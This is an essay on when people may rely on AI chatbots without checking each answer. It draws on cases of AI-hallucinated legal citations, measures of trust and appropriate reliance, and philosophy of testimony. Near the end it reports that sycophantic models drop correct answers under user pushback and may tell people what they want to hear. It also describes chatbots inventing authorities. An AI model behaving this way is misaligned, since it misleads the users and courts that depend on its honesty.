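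Finally, the critic says that Yuvaraj assumes the technology won't change. The commenter replies that hallucinations may be getting worse with new models. That now looks wrong, at least for invented references, which the newest models rarely produce. But the tool may still omit an important case, as the commenter also points out, or rely on law that has since changed. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) tested models on Indian contract law and found that their rate of confident errors peaked at 31.7%, with errors concentrated on recent changes such as the 2018 amendments to a statute on contract remedies. A lawyer could confirm that a cited case exists and that the model described it accurately, and still file an argument that the amendments had made obsolete.

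### What the rules require

The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024, applies lawyers' existing duties to their use of AI, including competence, confidentiality and candour to the court, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains. Under the opinion, how much a lawyer must check depends on the tool and the task. If she has tested a tool on a sample of contracts and found its summaries accurate, she doesn't necessarily have to read every contract in a larger set. This is close to the sampling that suits anyone with a large batch of similar items.

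*From Process to Evidence* (2026) sets out what a lawyer can do when checking would take a lot of work. She can decline the task, do it without the tool, use the tool only for the parts she can verify, check everything anyway, or check what she can and accept responsibility for the rest. Some of these choices may still expose her to liability. She may not rely on the tool without any review. She must also have evidence about that specific tool on that specific task, and a good general reputation isn't enough.

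Courts are stricter about the authorities that lawyers cite. In *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025), which the English High Court decided together with a second case, lawyers had cited fictitious authorities. *Responsible Legal Augmentation* describes the ruling as a middle course between banning AI and endorsing it uncritically, under which lawyers may use AI if they independently verify its output. In the second case, a solicitor had relied on his client's legal research, so the duty also covers AI output that reaches a lawyer through someone else. Lee's *AI Hallucinations and the Discipline of Legal Authority* reduces the requirement to two tests, that the authority exists and that it says what the lawyer claims.

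Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act puts part of the responsibility on the makers of high-risk AI systems, who must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely automatically, or too much, on a system's output. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* notes that the high-risk category includes systems intended to help judicial authorities research, interpret or apply the law. An ordinary chatbot that a lawyer uses to draft a letter generally falls outside it. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amending law had postponed high-risk duties. Those for the category that covers courts now start on 2 December 2027.

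For some documents, no amount of checking makes using AI acceptable. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026), which relays a Guardian report, describes a police officer who gave Microsoft's Copilot an interview transcript and asked for a victim's statement that would make a judge weep. The Court of Appeal said that no officer should ever prepare a witness statement this way. A witness statement matters because it is the witness's own account, and text that a chatbot wrote for effect isn't, even if it is accurate.

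### How often lawyers fail to check

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public database of court decisions about filings with AI-hallucinated content, usually fake citations. According to Vaquill, a legal technology company, the database listed 2,184 cases on 10 October 2026, 1,492 of them in the United States. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reported 1,600 in June, so the list grew by almost 600 in about four months.

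The count is probably far too low. The Volokh Conspiracy's *In One Day (Mar. 31), 17 U.S. Court Decisions* (2026) points out that many hallucinations go unnoticed, that judges don't mention all those they notice, and that most rulings come from state trial courts whose decisions are hard to find. We can infer little from the count about how often lawyers fail to check, because nobody knows how many filings involved AI. Its growth doesn't show that models are getting worse either, since more people are using them, courts have become more alert, and a ruling can appear long after the filing it concerns.

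Many of those who file invented cases aren't lawyers. Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, counted 100 suspected and confirmed British instances by late October. When his count stood at 38, people representing themselves accounted for 21 and lawyers for 10.

Some lawyers do check, but not independently. In a Louisiana case from 2026, a law clerk found fabricated quotations in the first draft of a lawyer's brief. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the new version without reading it. The judge found seven invented or misrepresented quotations, fined him $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course. In England, a senior crown prosecutor cited a made-up case to the High Court. The Guardian, quoted in *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (guestposter, 2026), understands that the case came from an AI response during an internet search. Search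 engines now mix AI text with their results, so even someone who avoids chatbots can pick up an invented case in a search.

Cao (2026), in *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection*, argues that sanctions keep lawyers checking because being caught costs more than the check. The strength of that incentive depends on the size of the sanction. At $349 an hour, a $1,000 fine equals less than three hours of work. If the fine were the lawyer's only loss and the court always caught her, a five-minute check of a citation would be worth her time only if the citation had at least about a 3% chance of being invented. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports a much larger penalty from a federal judge in New York. At $39,000, the same check would be worthwhile at a risk of about one in 1,300. Damage to the lawyer's reputation would raise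 the expected loss in both cases, while the chance of not being caught would lower it.

### Who pays for unchecked work

Yuvaraj's formula includes only the checking that the lawyer does herself. If she skips it, the tool's net value to her rises, but somebody else may have to do the checking. *AI Debt* (2026), a preprint, compares this to a loan that one person takes out and another repays. Judges, teachers, managers and colleagues have to check, correct or reject what the first user produced too quickly.

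If someone files a court document without checking a citation, the opponent, the judge and the judge's clerk may each have to look for the case. They may search for longer than the writer would have, because they don't know where the citation came from. Five minutes of checking by the writer would let them read on with more confidence.

Courts have begun to treat checking citations as partly the opposing lawyer's job. In *Dec v. Mullin*, the Seventh Circuit expressed concern that opposing counsel had also missed the fake cases, though it considered this less serious than filing them. In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), a California appeals court refused to award sanctions to opposing lawyers who hadn't alerted it to fabricated citations. A client can therefore end up paying her lawyer to check AI output that neither of them asked for. The $39,000 order moved some of this cost back, since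 the money went to the lawyers who had uncovered the fabrications.

Length adds to the burden of checking even when every citation is real. GSMinfo's *У британських судах знайшли десятки справ із вигаданими ШІ законами* quotes the president of the Law Society of England and Wales as saying that a lawyer using her own judgment will write three pages where an AI produces sixty pages of barely coherent text. At two minutes a page, three readers would spend a total of 18 minutes on the short document and six hours on the long one.

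British officials face a similar problem with complaints about parking fines and dirty streets. Vedomosti's *Как разбиваются сердца тех, кто влюбился в ИИ-бота* (2026), relaying the Guardian, reports that the average complaint has grown from one or two pages to twenty, with references to invented laws, while officials have the same deadlines to respond. Australian officials proposed charging a fee for each submission, but parliament rejected this in March 2026. A fee would make senders bear some of the cost of their complaints, but it would also deter people with a genuine grievance and little money.

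The recipients don't always catch the errors either. Cao cites a report on papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. At least 50 of the 300 papers examined contained fabricated citations that three to five expert reviewers had missed. The reviewers could have looked up every reference, but they had little time for each paper and faced no penalty for missing a fabricated one.

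Judges can fail in the same way. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) describes a Mississippi case in which a law clerk used AI to draft a temporary order against a state law on teaching. The order cited a nonexistent ruling, misquoted the law and attributed statements to fictitious people. The district court called the errors clerical and said they had not affected its reasoning. In October 2026 the appeals court threw out the later injunction and reassigned the case to another judge.

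## What trust, reliance and calibration mean and how they are measured

Trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour. The Louisiana lawyer who filed Claude's corrections without reading them relied on them, but he may have had doubts and no time to check. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), a study of how people choose among AI advisers, describes trust as a willingness to accept vulnerability to another party, and reliance as acting on that party's advice. It notes that people may accept advice despite reservations about the system. Some philosophers define trust more strictly, as having stopped questioning the source. Trustworthiness is a property of the source, and for a chatbot that answers factual questions it depends mostly on how often the answers are right.

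Trust, reliance and trustworthiness can each occur without the other two. Suppose three tourists can't read the signs at a foreign railway station. The first is convinced that his translation app never makes mistakes. The app is poor, but he never opens it because a guide reads everything to him, so he trusts it without relying on it. The second knows that her app is poor but follows its translation of the departure board because there is nobody to ask. She relies on it without trusting it. The third stopped using an excellent app after it made one mistake. His app is trustworthy, but he neither trusts nor relies on it.

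How much people say they trust a system also only partly predicts how much they rely on it. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's scores on a trust questionnaire correlated at only 0.425 with how often they followed the AI's recommendation, so the scores accounted for about 18% of the variation. People who made more use of the underlying evidence tended to report less trust. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, point out that people also rely on a system to save time, reduce their workload or find out what it can do. A survey that finds low trust in chatbots therefore doesn't show that people check the answers.

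### Calibrated trust

Researchers usually start from John Lee and Katrina See's *Trust in Automation* (2004), which defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve her goals when she is uncertain and vulnerable. Lee and See use the terms calibration, resolution and specificity to describe how well trust fits a system.

Calibration is the match between a person's trust and what the system can do. If a chatbot answers 80% of a user's questions correctly and she expects about 80%, her trust is calibrated. If she expects 95%, she overtrusts it, and if she expects 60%, she distrusts it.

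Resolution is how finely a user's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Suppose half her questions are about capital cities, where the chatbot is right 98% of the time, and half are about old census figures, where it is right 62% of the time. If she expects 80% on both, her trust is calibrated on average but has no resolution. She knows how many errors to expect overall, but not that most of them will be in the census figures. If she expected 95% on capitals and 65% on census figures, she could check only the census figures.

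Specificity is how closely a user's trust is tied to a particular part of the system or a particular time. Someone who trusts a chatbot's quotations but not its arithmetic has more specific trust than someone who trusts or distrusts "AI" as a whole. Trust that is specific to a time changes when the system changes, as the free version of ChatGPT did in October.

Trusting a system too much or too little can lead to errors. According to Ibrahim and colleagues, Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley (1997) called excessive reliance on automation misuse and insufficient reliance disuse. Disuse includes both ignoring a correct answer and never opening the program. Experiments that show everyone the AI's advice can't detect who would never have opened the program.

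### The model's own calibration

Engineers use "calibrated" differently, to describe a model's confidence. A model is calibrated if about 70% of the answers to which it assigns a 70% probability are right, and likewise for every other probability. Anthropic's Mythos Preview is well calibrated, according to one digest of its test results, but even if that is true, its users may trust it too much or too little.

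A user can also have calibrated trust in a chatbot that is poorly calibrated. Suppose a chatbot gives 90% confidence for answers that are right only 70% of the time. The chatbot is overconfident, but a user who has learned to read its "90%" as 70% has calibrated trust. A model's calibration helps a user only if she sees its confidence in a form she understands. Ibrahim and colleagues write that language models can't yet express their uncertainty reliably, and that people interpret unhedged statements as confident.

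### Why less overreliance can mean more mistakes

Overreliance is accepting a wrong answer, and underreliance is rejecting a right one. A warning can reduce overreliance and still leave people making more mistakes, so measuring overreliance alone isn't enough to judge it.

Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers, 80 of them right. At first, the user accepts 95% of the right answers and 80% of the wrong ones. When she rejects an answer, she works out her own and gets it right half the time. A general warning that the chatbot makes mistakes lowers both percentages, while a cue that marks doubtful answers lowers only the percentage of wrong answers she accepts.

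| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 95% (76 of 80) | 80% (16 of 20) | 80 |
| General warning | 85% (68 of 80) | 59% (about 12 of 20) | 78 |
| Cue on doubtful answers | 95% (76 of 80) | 40% (8 of 20) | 84 |

Without help, she accepts 76 right answers, rejects 8 answers and gets 4 of those right herself, for a total of 80 right answers. After the warning, she accepts only 68 right answers, rejects about 20 and gets 10 of those right, for a total of 78. Her overreliance has fallen by a quarter, but she has worked out 12 more answers by hand and ends up with two fewer right answers.

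Signal detection theory, which psychologists adapted from radar engineering, explains the difference. Imagine that every answer gives the user some impression of how sound it is. Right answers tend to make a better impression than wrong ones, but the two sets of impressions overlap, and each follows a bell curve of the same width. The user accepts whatever lies above some threshold. Her discrimination is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, in standard deviations:

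*d*′ = *z*(share of right answers accepted) − *z*(share of wrong answers accepted)

Here *z* converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Without help, her *d*′ is 1.64 − 0.84 = 0.80. With the warning it is almost the same, 1.04 − 0.23 = 0.81, because the warning only raised her threshold for accepting an answer, so she rejects more right answers as well as more wrong ones. With the cue, *d*′ rises to 1.64 + 0.25 = 1.90, because wrong answers now look less convincing to her and she can reject more of them without rejecting more right ones.

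According to the theory, she should accept an answer whenever it is more likely to be right than her own work, which in this example means a threshold of 50%. With a *d*′ of 0.80, she would then accept 98% of the right answers and 91% of the wrong ones, and get 80.3 correct answers on average. Because she discriminates poorly, she should rely on the chatbot slightly more than she did before the warning.

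This result depends on how accurate she is without the chatbot. The general warning helps her if she correctly answers more than about 66% of the questions where she rejects the chatbot's answer. A warning can therefore help an expert but harm a beginner who uses the same chatbot.

It also follows that calibrated trust doesn't require people to rely on answers at the same rate as they are correct. Suppose a user knows that 80 of 100 answers are right but can't tell which ones. If she accepts 80 at random and works out the other 20 herself, she gets 64 right from the chatbot and 10 from her own work, or 74 in total. If she accepts them all, she gets 80. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest plotting how often people rely on answers against how often those answers are correct. The plot would show whether people distinguish good answers from bad ones, but a user whose reliance equalled the accuracy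 at every point would make avoidable mistakes.

The same problem can occur in real data. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment on AI advice based on several kinds of data, adding explanations raised the measure of appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But the effect of explanations on how often people followed the advice did not differ detectably between right and wrong advice. People overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without them. The paper warns against reading the gain as evidence that explanations help people tell right advice from wrong.

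### Separating reliance from agreement

Another weakness of acceptance rates is that they include agreement the chatbot did not cause. If a user already believed that a shop opens on Sundays and the chatbot gives the same answer, she counts as having accepted it, even though she would have said the same without the chatbot.

Max Schemmer and colleagues proposed a way around this in 2023. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of the field's measurements, quote their definition of appropriate reliance as the human ability to discriminate between correct and incorrect AI advice "and to act upon that discrimination". To measure it, researchers have people answer a question alone, show them the AI's advice and let them answer again. They then calculate two ratios, using only the cases in which one party was right and the other wrong:

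relative AI reliance = (cases where the user was wrong and switched to right advice) / (all cases where the user was wrong and the advice was right)

relative self-reliance = (cases where the user was right and resisted wrong advice) / (all cases where the user was right and the advice was wrong)

Both measures run from 0 to 1, and a user who always knew whether to trust her own answer or the chatbot's would score 1 on each. Suppose a user answers 100 yes/no questions before she sees the chatbot's answers.

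| | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|
| User right at first | 50 | 10 |
| User wrong at first | 30 | 10 |

If she switches on 18 of the 30 questions where only the chatbot was right, her relative AI reliance is 60%. If she keeps her answer on 7 of the 10 where only she was right, her relative self-reliance is 70%. Assuming she never changes an answer the chatbot agrees with, her total rises from 60 to 75.

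The user would have done better by always following the chatbot, despite these respectable-looking scores, because they resisted 7 wrong answers but refused 12 right ones. Always following it would have given a relative self-reliance of zero but 80 right answers. Neither high ratios nor equal ones guarantee a good result, because the ratios don't show how many cases each is based on.

Researchers need both ratios because an intervention can raise one and lower the other. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people shown explanations with examples had higher relative AI reliance than people shown explanations that listed the features behind the advice. The people shown examples also had lower relative self-reliance than people given no explanations. Both estimates were very imprecise, with the first difference between 0.3 and 32.9 points and the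 second between 1.0 and 24.6. Still, reporting only relative AI reliance would have made the examples look like a clear success.

### What a rational user would have done

In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue that the usual definition of appropriate reliance, accepting the AI's recommendation when it is correct and rejecting it when it isn't, leads to contradictions. When people with an AI's help do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, they seem to rely on the AI too little. Yet researchers often find that most of these people's mistakes come from accepting wrong recommendations, which counts as relying too much under that definition.

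The user with 100 yes/no questions is in this position. She ends up with 25 mistakes. In 13 she accepted a wrong answer, including the 10 where she and the chatbot were both wrong from the start, and in 12 she rejected a right one. By that count her main fault is overreliance. But if she had always followed the chatbot, she would have made only 20 mistakes.

Guo and colleagues attribute the problem to judging each decision by its outcome. Someone who follows an answer with a 95% chance of being right has decided well even if the answer turns out to be wrong. The usual definition also counts all mistakes equally, whether the user's own answer was almost as likely to be right as the AI's or much less likely.

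Their alternative looks at reliance as a rate. A user's reliance level is the probability that she adopts the AI's answer when it differs from her own:

*γ* = P(she adopts the AI's answer | the AI's answer differs from hers)

The appropriate level of reliance is how much a rational decision-maker would rely on the tool if they had the same information and knew what it implied about how likely each party is to be right. Overreliance means relying more than this, and underreliance means relying less.

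The user and the chatbot disagreed on 40 questions, and she followed it on 21 of them, so her reliance level is 52.5%. The appropriate level depends on what information she could have used to decide when to follow it. Suppose 28 of the disagreements were about general knowledge, where the chatbot was right on 26, and 12 were about her own trade, where it was right on only 4. A rational user would follow the chatbot on all the general questions and herself on all the trade questions, which is a reliance level of 70%. She would get 34 of the 40 disagreements right, or 84 questions in total with the 50 on which both were right at first. The actual user's reliance level is below 70%, so she underrelies.

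Guo and colleagues then split the shortfall into two parts. They ask how well a rational user would do if she had to keep the actual user's reliance level. She would follow the chatbot on 21 of the general questions and trust herself on everything else, which gives 78 right on average. With *R* for the rational user's score (84), *R*ᵐ for her score at the fixed level (78), *B* for the actual score (75) and *R*₀ for the score from always following the better of the two (80), the losses are

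reliance loss = (*R* − *R*ᵐ) / (*R* − *R*₀) = 6/4 = 1.5

discrimination loss = (*R*ᵐ − *B*) / (*R* − *R*₀) = 3/4 = 0.75

Dividing each loss by *R* − *R*₀ expresses it as a multiple of the most anyone could gain by choosing between the two sources case by case. The user loses six answers by following the chatbot too rarely and three by following it on the wrong questions, so she would gain more from learning how accurate it is than from learning to spot its errors.

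This sense of discrimination differs from the one in signal detection theory. If nothing distinguished a chatbot's wrong answers from its right ones, a user's *d*′ would be zero, but she would have no discrimination loss because a rational user couldn't have told them apart either.

Guo and colleagues applied the framework to three published experiments. In one, by Bansal and colleagues, people answered questions from the American law school admission test with advice from an AI about as accurate as they were. Explanations of the advice didn't help, and Bansal and colleagues suspected that the explanations had made people rely on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues confirmed that people followed the AI more often than a rational user would, but found that this did little harm, because nearly all the loss came from following it on the wrong questions.

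In another experiment, Lai and Tan had people decide whether hotel reviews were genuine. The AI was so much better at this than the participants that even a rational user would have gained almost nothing by combining their judgments with its predictions. The experiment therefore had little chance of showing that people and AI do better together than the AI alone. In the last experiment, by Fogliato and colleagues, people predicted whether defendants would be arrested again. Those who made their own prediction before seeing the AI's came closer to the appropriate level of reliance, but were slightly worse at choosing when to follow the AI.

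The size of a discrimination loss depends on how well the imaginary rational user does, which is hard to estimate. When every case is unique, as a hotel review is, researchers can't tell from the data how often the AI is right on identical cases. The main calculation treats the rational user as if she knew how each case turned out. Nobody could meet that standard, so the calculation can make real people look worse than they are. Guo and colleagues report that their conclusions held when they grouped similar cases instead. The framework also covers only a choice between two given answers, so it leaves out users who compare their own estimate with the chatbot's and settle on a figure in between.

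### What the experiments have measured

Researchers have not settled on one set of measures. Raees and Papangelis searched for experiments with objective measures of appropriate reliance and found 22. Ten compare final decisions with the AI's advice, ten use Schemmer's approach, and two use a scheme by Cabitza and colleagues that classifies the AI's influence as helpful or harmful. When a user who was wrong switches to right advice, this counts as "appropriate reliance" in the first approach, "correct AI reliance" in Schemmer's and "beneficial over-reliance" in Cabitza's. When the user and the AI are both wrong from the start and the user keeps her answer, this counts as overreliance in the first approach but is left out of Schemmer's. Two studies can therefore report different rates of overreliance for identical behaviour.

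Thirteen of the 22 studies measured overreliance as such, but only eight measured underreliance, which Raees and Papangelis conclude researchers have somewhat neglected. If a study had tested the general warning in the earlier example and reported only overreliance, it would have shown overreliance falling from 80% to 59% but missed the extra mistakes.

Most of the evidence comes from people with little at stake. Twenty of the studies used laypeople or paid online workers, often on tasks outside their expertise, and seven used a simulated AI. Raees and Papangelis also find that questionnaires about trust or confidence don't measure whether people rely on AI appropriately, since someone may trust a system just because it agrees with them.

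The measures fit chatbots badly. In 20 of the 22 studies, people gave their own answer before they saw the AI's. Someone who asks a chatbot how many elevator operators there were in 1980 usually has no answer of her own, so neither of Schemmer's ratios applies to her. Ibrahim and colleagues add that users don't accept or reject a conversation at a single moment, and that a user may adopt one claim from a long reply and reject another, or accept the chatbot's argument but not its recommendation. They propose measuring how much of the chatbot's text remains in the user's final version, or how her reliance changes from one exchange to the next.

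For questions without a clear right answer, they suggest judging reliance by results, so that a user overrelies if she follows the chatbot and doesn't achieve her goal. This lets researchers study advice about careers or relationships, but it brings back the problem Guo and colleagues identified, because a person who takes sound career advice and then loses her job in a recession would count as having relied too much.

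Schemmer's ratios and Guo's losses also leave out the time people spend checking. A user who looks up every answer in a perfect source can score 1 on both of Schemmer's ratios even though the chatbot has saved her no time. A user who accepts every answer unchecked shows no overreliance if the chatbot happens to make no mistakes. Ibrahim and colleagues recommend recording whether people open the sources and ask follow-up questions, because high reliance with little checking may be a sign of overreliance even when the usual measures look good. Checking little may also be the right choice when errors are rare or harmless.

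## Whether one may rely on a source without checking each answer

People don't usually check each thermometer reading against a second thermometer. They may have compared theirs once with one they knew to be accurate and relied on it since. Premise 2 of the checking argument leaves out this possibility. Even if nothing distinguishes a chatbot's wrong answers from its right ones, a user might test the chatbot itself and then rely on what it writes. Philosophers have long debated when people may rely on speakers and instruments in this way.

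### Trust as an end to questioning

In *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen defines trusting a source on some subject as having an unquestioning attitude toward what it provides on that subject. Someone with this attitude tends to accept what the source provides and to set aside doubts about doing so. A beginning climber may know that modern ropes don't break in normal use, and hang her whole weight on one, yet worry about it all the way up. She relies on the rope without trusting it, whereas an experienced climber trusts her rope and thinks about the climb.

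By this definition, someone who checks every answer doesn't trust the chatbot at all, however accurate she believes it to be. That includes anyone who strictly follows Anthropic's advice to double-check responses.

Nguyen thinks people need unquestioning trust because their minds are limited. He and his spouse keep a shared shopping list on their phones, and whoever is in the shop buys what is on it. If he stopped at each item to ask who had added it and whether it was a mistake, he would redo the thinking the list was supposed to save him. According to the checking argument, having to check a chatbot's answers removes its value for the same reason.

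Trust of this kind doesn't have to be blind. Climbers learn to trust a rope by falling on it again and again until they are bored. People can also question a source in general while accepting each thing it tells them. Nguyen imagines a memory researcher, Esi, who studies how memory fails and knows that hers fails too, but still goes to her doctor's appointment at the time she remembers. A chatbot's user could likewise follow the published error rates closely and still accept each answer without checking it.

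Nguyen explains what people gain from trust but doesn't establish which sources deserve it. He stresses that trust is both efficient and dangerous because it removes checks, which lets an error pass straight into whatever the person does next.

### Depending on experts

In *Epistemic Dependence*, John Hardwig (1985) makes the stronger claim that thinking for oneself is sometimes less rational than deferring to others. He believes that smoking causes lung cancer, though he has never gathered the evidence. His belief is justified because he has good reasons to believe that other people have good reasons to believe it. His own reasons are about those people, for instance that they have done the necessary research. A layman who insisted on forming his own judgment about everything would end up with cruder and less tested beliefs.

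One of Hardwig's examples is a particle physics paper with 99 authors. About 50 physicists collected the data, and five groups then measured 300,000 events to find the 47 they wanted. Many of the paper's authors wouldn't have known how the team had arrived at a given number in it. If people had to check every claim personally in order to know it, nobody would know the paper's result.

A layman can check on an expert, but usually by asking other experts, which leaves him dependent on them too. Hardwig says he may refuse to defer if he has grounds to think the expert is biased, lying or covering for colleagues. Such suspicions matter more to a layman than to the expert's peers, because the peers can test the arguments directly.

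Chatbot answers don't always meet Hardwig's condition that a chain of authority must end with someone who has the evidence. When a chatbot writes that smoking causes lung cancer, the chain leads back through its training text to researchers who studied the question. But when ChatGPT gave Evans the wrong numbers of elevator operators, the chain probably didn't lead back to anyone who had counted them. The two kinds of answer look alike, so a user can't infer from a confident answer that someone has done the research.

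*Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) argues that a language model draws on human testimony but lacks a speaker's standing or responsibility. It predicts that models will preserve the general patterns of a practice more consistently than the identity of sources or their exact words. If that is right, users should be more cautious about a chatbot's attributions and quotations than about its broad outline of a subject.

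### Believing what people say

Philosophers of testimony ask what entitles a hearer to believe a speaker. Gelfert (2018) explains in *Testimony* that most of them agree people learn a great deal from one another, and that even David Hume thought no kind of reasoning was more common or more useful than reasoning from testimony. Philosophers disagree about how and when such learning works.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* describes two main camps. Reductionists, from Hume to Elizabeth Fricker, hold that a hearer needs positive reasons to think the speaker is reliable, and that these reasons must not ultimately rest on more testimony. Anti-reductionists, such as C. A. J. Coady and Tyler Burge, hold that a hearer may believe what she is told by default, unless she has a "defeater", a reason to think it is false or unlikely to be true.

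Some reductionists argue that because people have mostly told us the truth, any one speaker probably has too. Coady objected that nobody has time to confirm enough history, medicine and biology to establish that people mostly tell the truth, and that checking one speaker by asking another is circular. Fricker objected that testimony is too varied to generalize about in this way. Your friends, for example, are probably very reliable about the music they like but may be much less reliable about politics.

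Other reductionists require only evidence that this speaker is reliable on this sort of subject. If a friend says he has a new puppy, you can rely on earlier occasions when he said the same thing and you went to his house and saw the puppy. Critics think even this requirement is too strict. A three-year-old can't have checked her parents' record, and a traveller who asks a stranger the way to her hotel knows almost nothing about him, yet both seem entitled to believe what they are told.

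The main complaint against anti-reductionism is that it permits gullibility. Jennifer Lackey imagines someone who sees aliens drop a notebook, apparently written in English, which reports that tigers have eaten some of the aliens' friends. This person has no particular reason to doubt the report, but no reason to believe it either, so accepting it seems irrational.

On a reductionist view, a chatbot's user needs reasons to think that this chatbot is reliable on this kind of question. Her own past checks can provide them, but the good record of human speakers can't. Published test scores are also testimony, so she can use them only if she has reasons to believe the testers, and those reasons must eventually rest on something other than testimony.

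Anti-reductionists hold that a user may believe an answer unless she has a defeater, which is a reason to doubt it. The notice under the text box saying that the chatbot can make mistakes is a weak defeater, since human speakers make mistakes too, and the notice doesn't make any particular answer unlikely to be true. A test in which the chatbot got most questions on a topic wrong would be a strong defeater. But the right to believe by default may not cover chatbots at all. Thomas Reid, an eighteenth-century defender of the view, based it on a human disposition to tell the truth. Burge argued that an intelligible message is normally a sign of a rational source. Language models produce intelligible sentences whether or not the sentences are true, so their fluency is weak evidence of such a source.

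On a hybrid view, the hearer needs only enough reason for belief not to be irrational, provided the speaker is reliable. For chatbots, this would make the user responsible for having some evidence and the maker responsible for building a reliable system.

None of these positions supports premise 2. Even a strict reductionist doesn't require the hearer to check each statement independently. A defender of the premise can reply that chatbots haven't been shown to be reliable enough to be trusted this way. That may be true on some topics, but a user can test how reliable they are on those topics.

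### Whether a chatbot's answer is testimony

This dispute applies directly to chatbots only if their answers count as testimony. *The Inconsistency Critique* (2026) uses Miranda (not Elizabeth) Fricker's distinction between an informant and a mere source. People ask whether a mere source, such as a thermometer, is calibrated, not whether it is honest. They ask whether an informant is sincere and well placed to know, challenge her claims, and take her retractions seriously. The paper argues that in practice people treat AI systems as informants.

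Questioning a chatbot as one would a witness can mislead users. When a witness withdraws a claim under questioning, that is good evidence against the claim. A chatbot's withdrawal is much weaker evidence, because sycophantic models also abandon correct answers when a user objects.

*Grounding Without Corrective Control* discusses Ruyant's view that chatbot outputs are props in a game of make-believe, so a sentence can be correct within the game but false about the world. He applies this view to a system only to the extent that it isn't trained on direct input from the world. *The Polite Liar* (2025) instead judges an output by the function it serves for the reader. If a chatbot writes "Your package arrives Tuesday" without access to tracking data, the claim is unjustified, whatever is going on inside the model.

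The practical approach is enough for a user deciding whether to check an answer. She needs to know what evidence the system had and how often such answers are right. She doesn't need to settle whether the system has asserted anything.

### Instruments that people test and then read

Reliabilists offer the most direct defence of reading a thermometer without checking it. According to Alvin Goldman's process reliabilism, a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman compares such a process to a good espresso machine. If a reliable machine makes you a good cup today and you can still use it tomorrow, your next cup will probably be good too. A bad machine can also make a good cup by luck, but that doesn't make the next one likely to be good.

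Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, apply this idea to computer simulations, which involve far too many steps for anyone to follow. In their computational reliabilism, a researcher is justified in believing a result if it comes from a reliable simulation. They name four sources of evidence that a simulation is reliable:

- Verification and validation. Verification tests whether the program correctly solves the mathematical model behind it, and validation tests whether the results match measurements of the real world.
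- Robustness analysis, which tests whether models with different structures give the same result. In one example, researchers compared two very different simulations of an epidemic in Italy.
- The history of successful and unsuccessful implementations.
- Expert knowledge, which is rather weak evidence by itself.

A researcher can use all four without following the computation step by step or confirming each new result separately.

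In Goldman's process reliabilism, a belief that comes from a reliable process is justified even if the person who holds it has no idea that the process is reliable. Suppose two users accept everything their chatbots write, and only one of the chatbots is accurate. On Goldman's theory, only the beliefs of the user with the accurate chatbot would be justified, though neither user could tell whether hers was accurate. Durán and Formanek therefore also require reasons to believe in the tests that support a simulation. They admit that they can't say where this chain of reasons ends.

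*The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (2025) gives this difference more weight. It concludes that chatbots increasingly meet reliabilist standards for knowledge but fail internalist ones, which require access to the rational grounds for a belief, and it defends the internalist standard. A user could accept that she lacks knowledge in this demanding sense and still act sensibly on an answer that is very probably right.

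Even for a reliabilist, a high test score justifies relying on a source only if there is some reason to expect the accuracy to hold outside the test. *Beyond transparency* (Durán 2025), which extends reliabilism to machine learning, discusses a neural network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 to separate criminals from non-criminals by their faces. On about 1,850 photographs it scored 0.954 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When Wu and Zhang retrained it with random labels, it did no better than chance, so the original network had apparently picked up some real difference between the two sets of photographs. Durán argues that nobody would be justified in calling a man a criminal on this basis, because criminality depends on laws and social conditions that the network had no information about.

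Reliabilism also sets too low a bar for practical decisions. Durán calls an algorithm reliable if its outputs are true most of the time. A chatbot that was right 60% of the time would count as reliable, but a lawyer who filed its answers unchecked would soon be in trouble. How reliable a source must be before a user can skip checking depends on how much an error would harm her and how long checking takes.

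### How a novice can judge an expert

Most users can't run a validation study. They are in the position of the novice in Goldman's *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), who has to choose between two disagreeing experts on a subject she doesn't understand. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence she can use: the arguments the experts give, how many other experts agree with each of them, what other experts think of their competence (including their credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records.

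Smooth argument and agreement among experts are weak evidence about chatbots. A novice who can't follow an expert's argument may still notice who answers objections more smoothly, but a language model can write a smooth reply in defence of a wrong answer. Goldman warns that agreement adds little when one expert repeats another, and different language models make many of the same errors.

Published evaluations resemble credentials because they report how a model did on a test that someone else set and marked. A chatbot has no career to protect, but its maker has a financial interest in users liking the answers. A model that has learned to please people may therefore tell them what they want to hear. Hardwig's layman could count this as a reason not to defer to the chatbot when it agrees with him.

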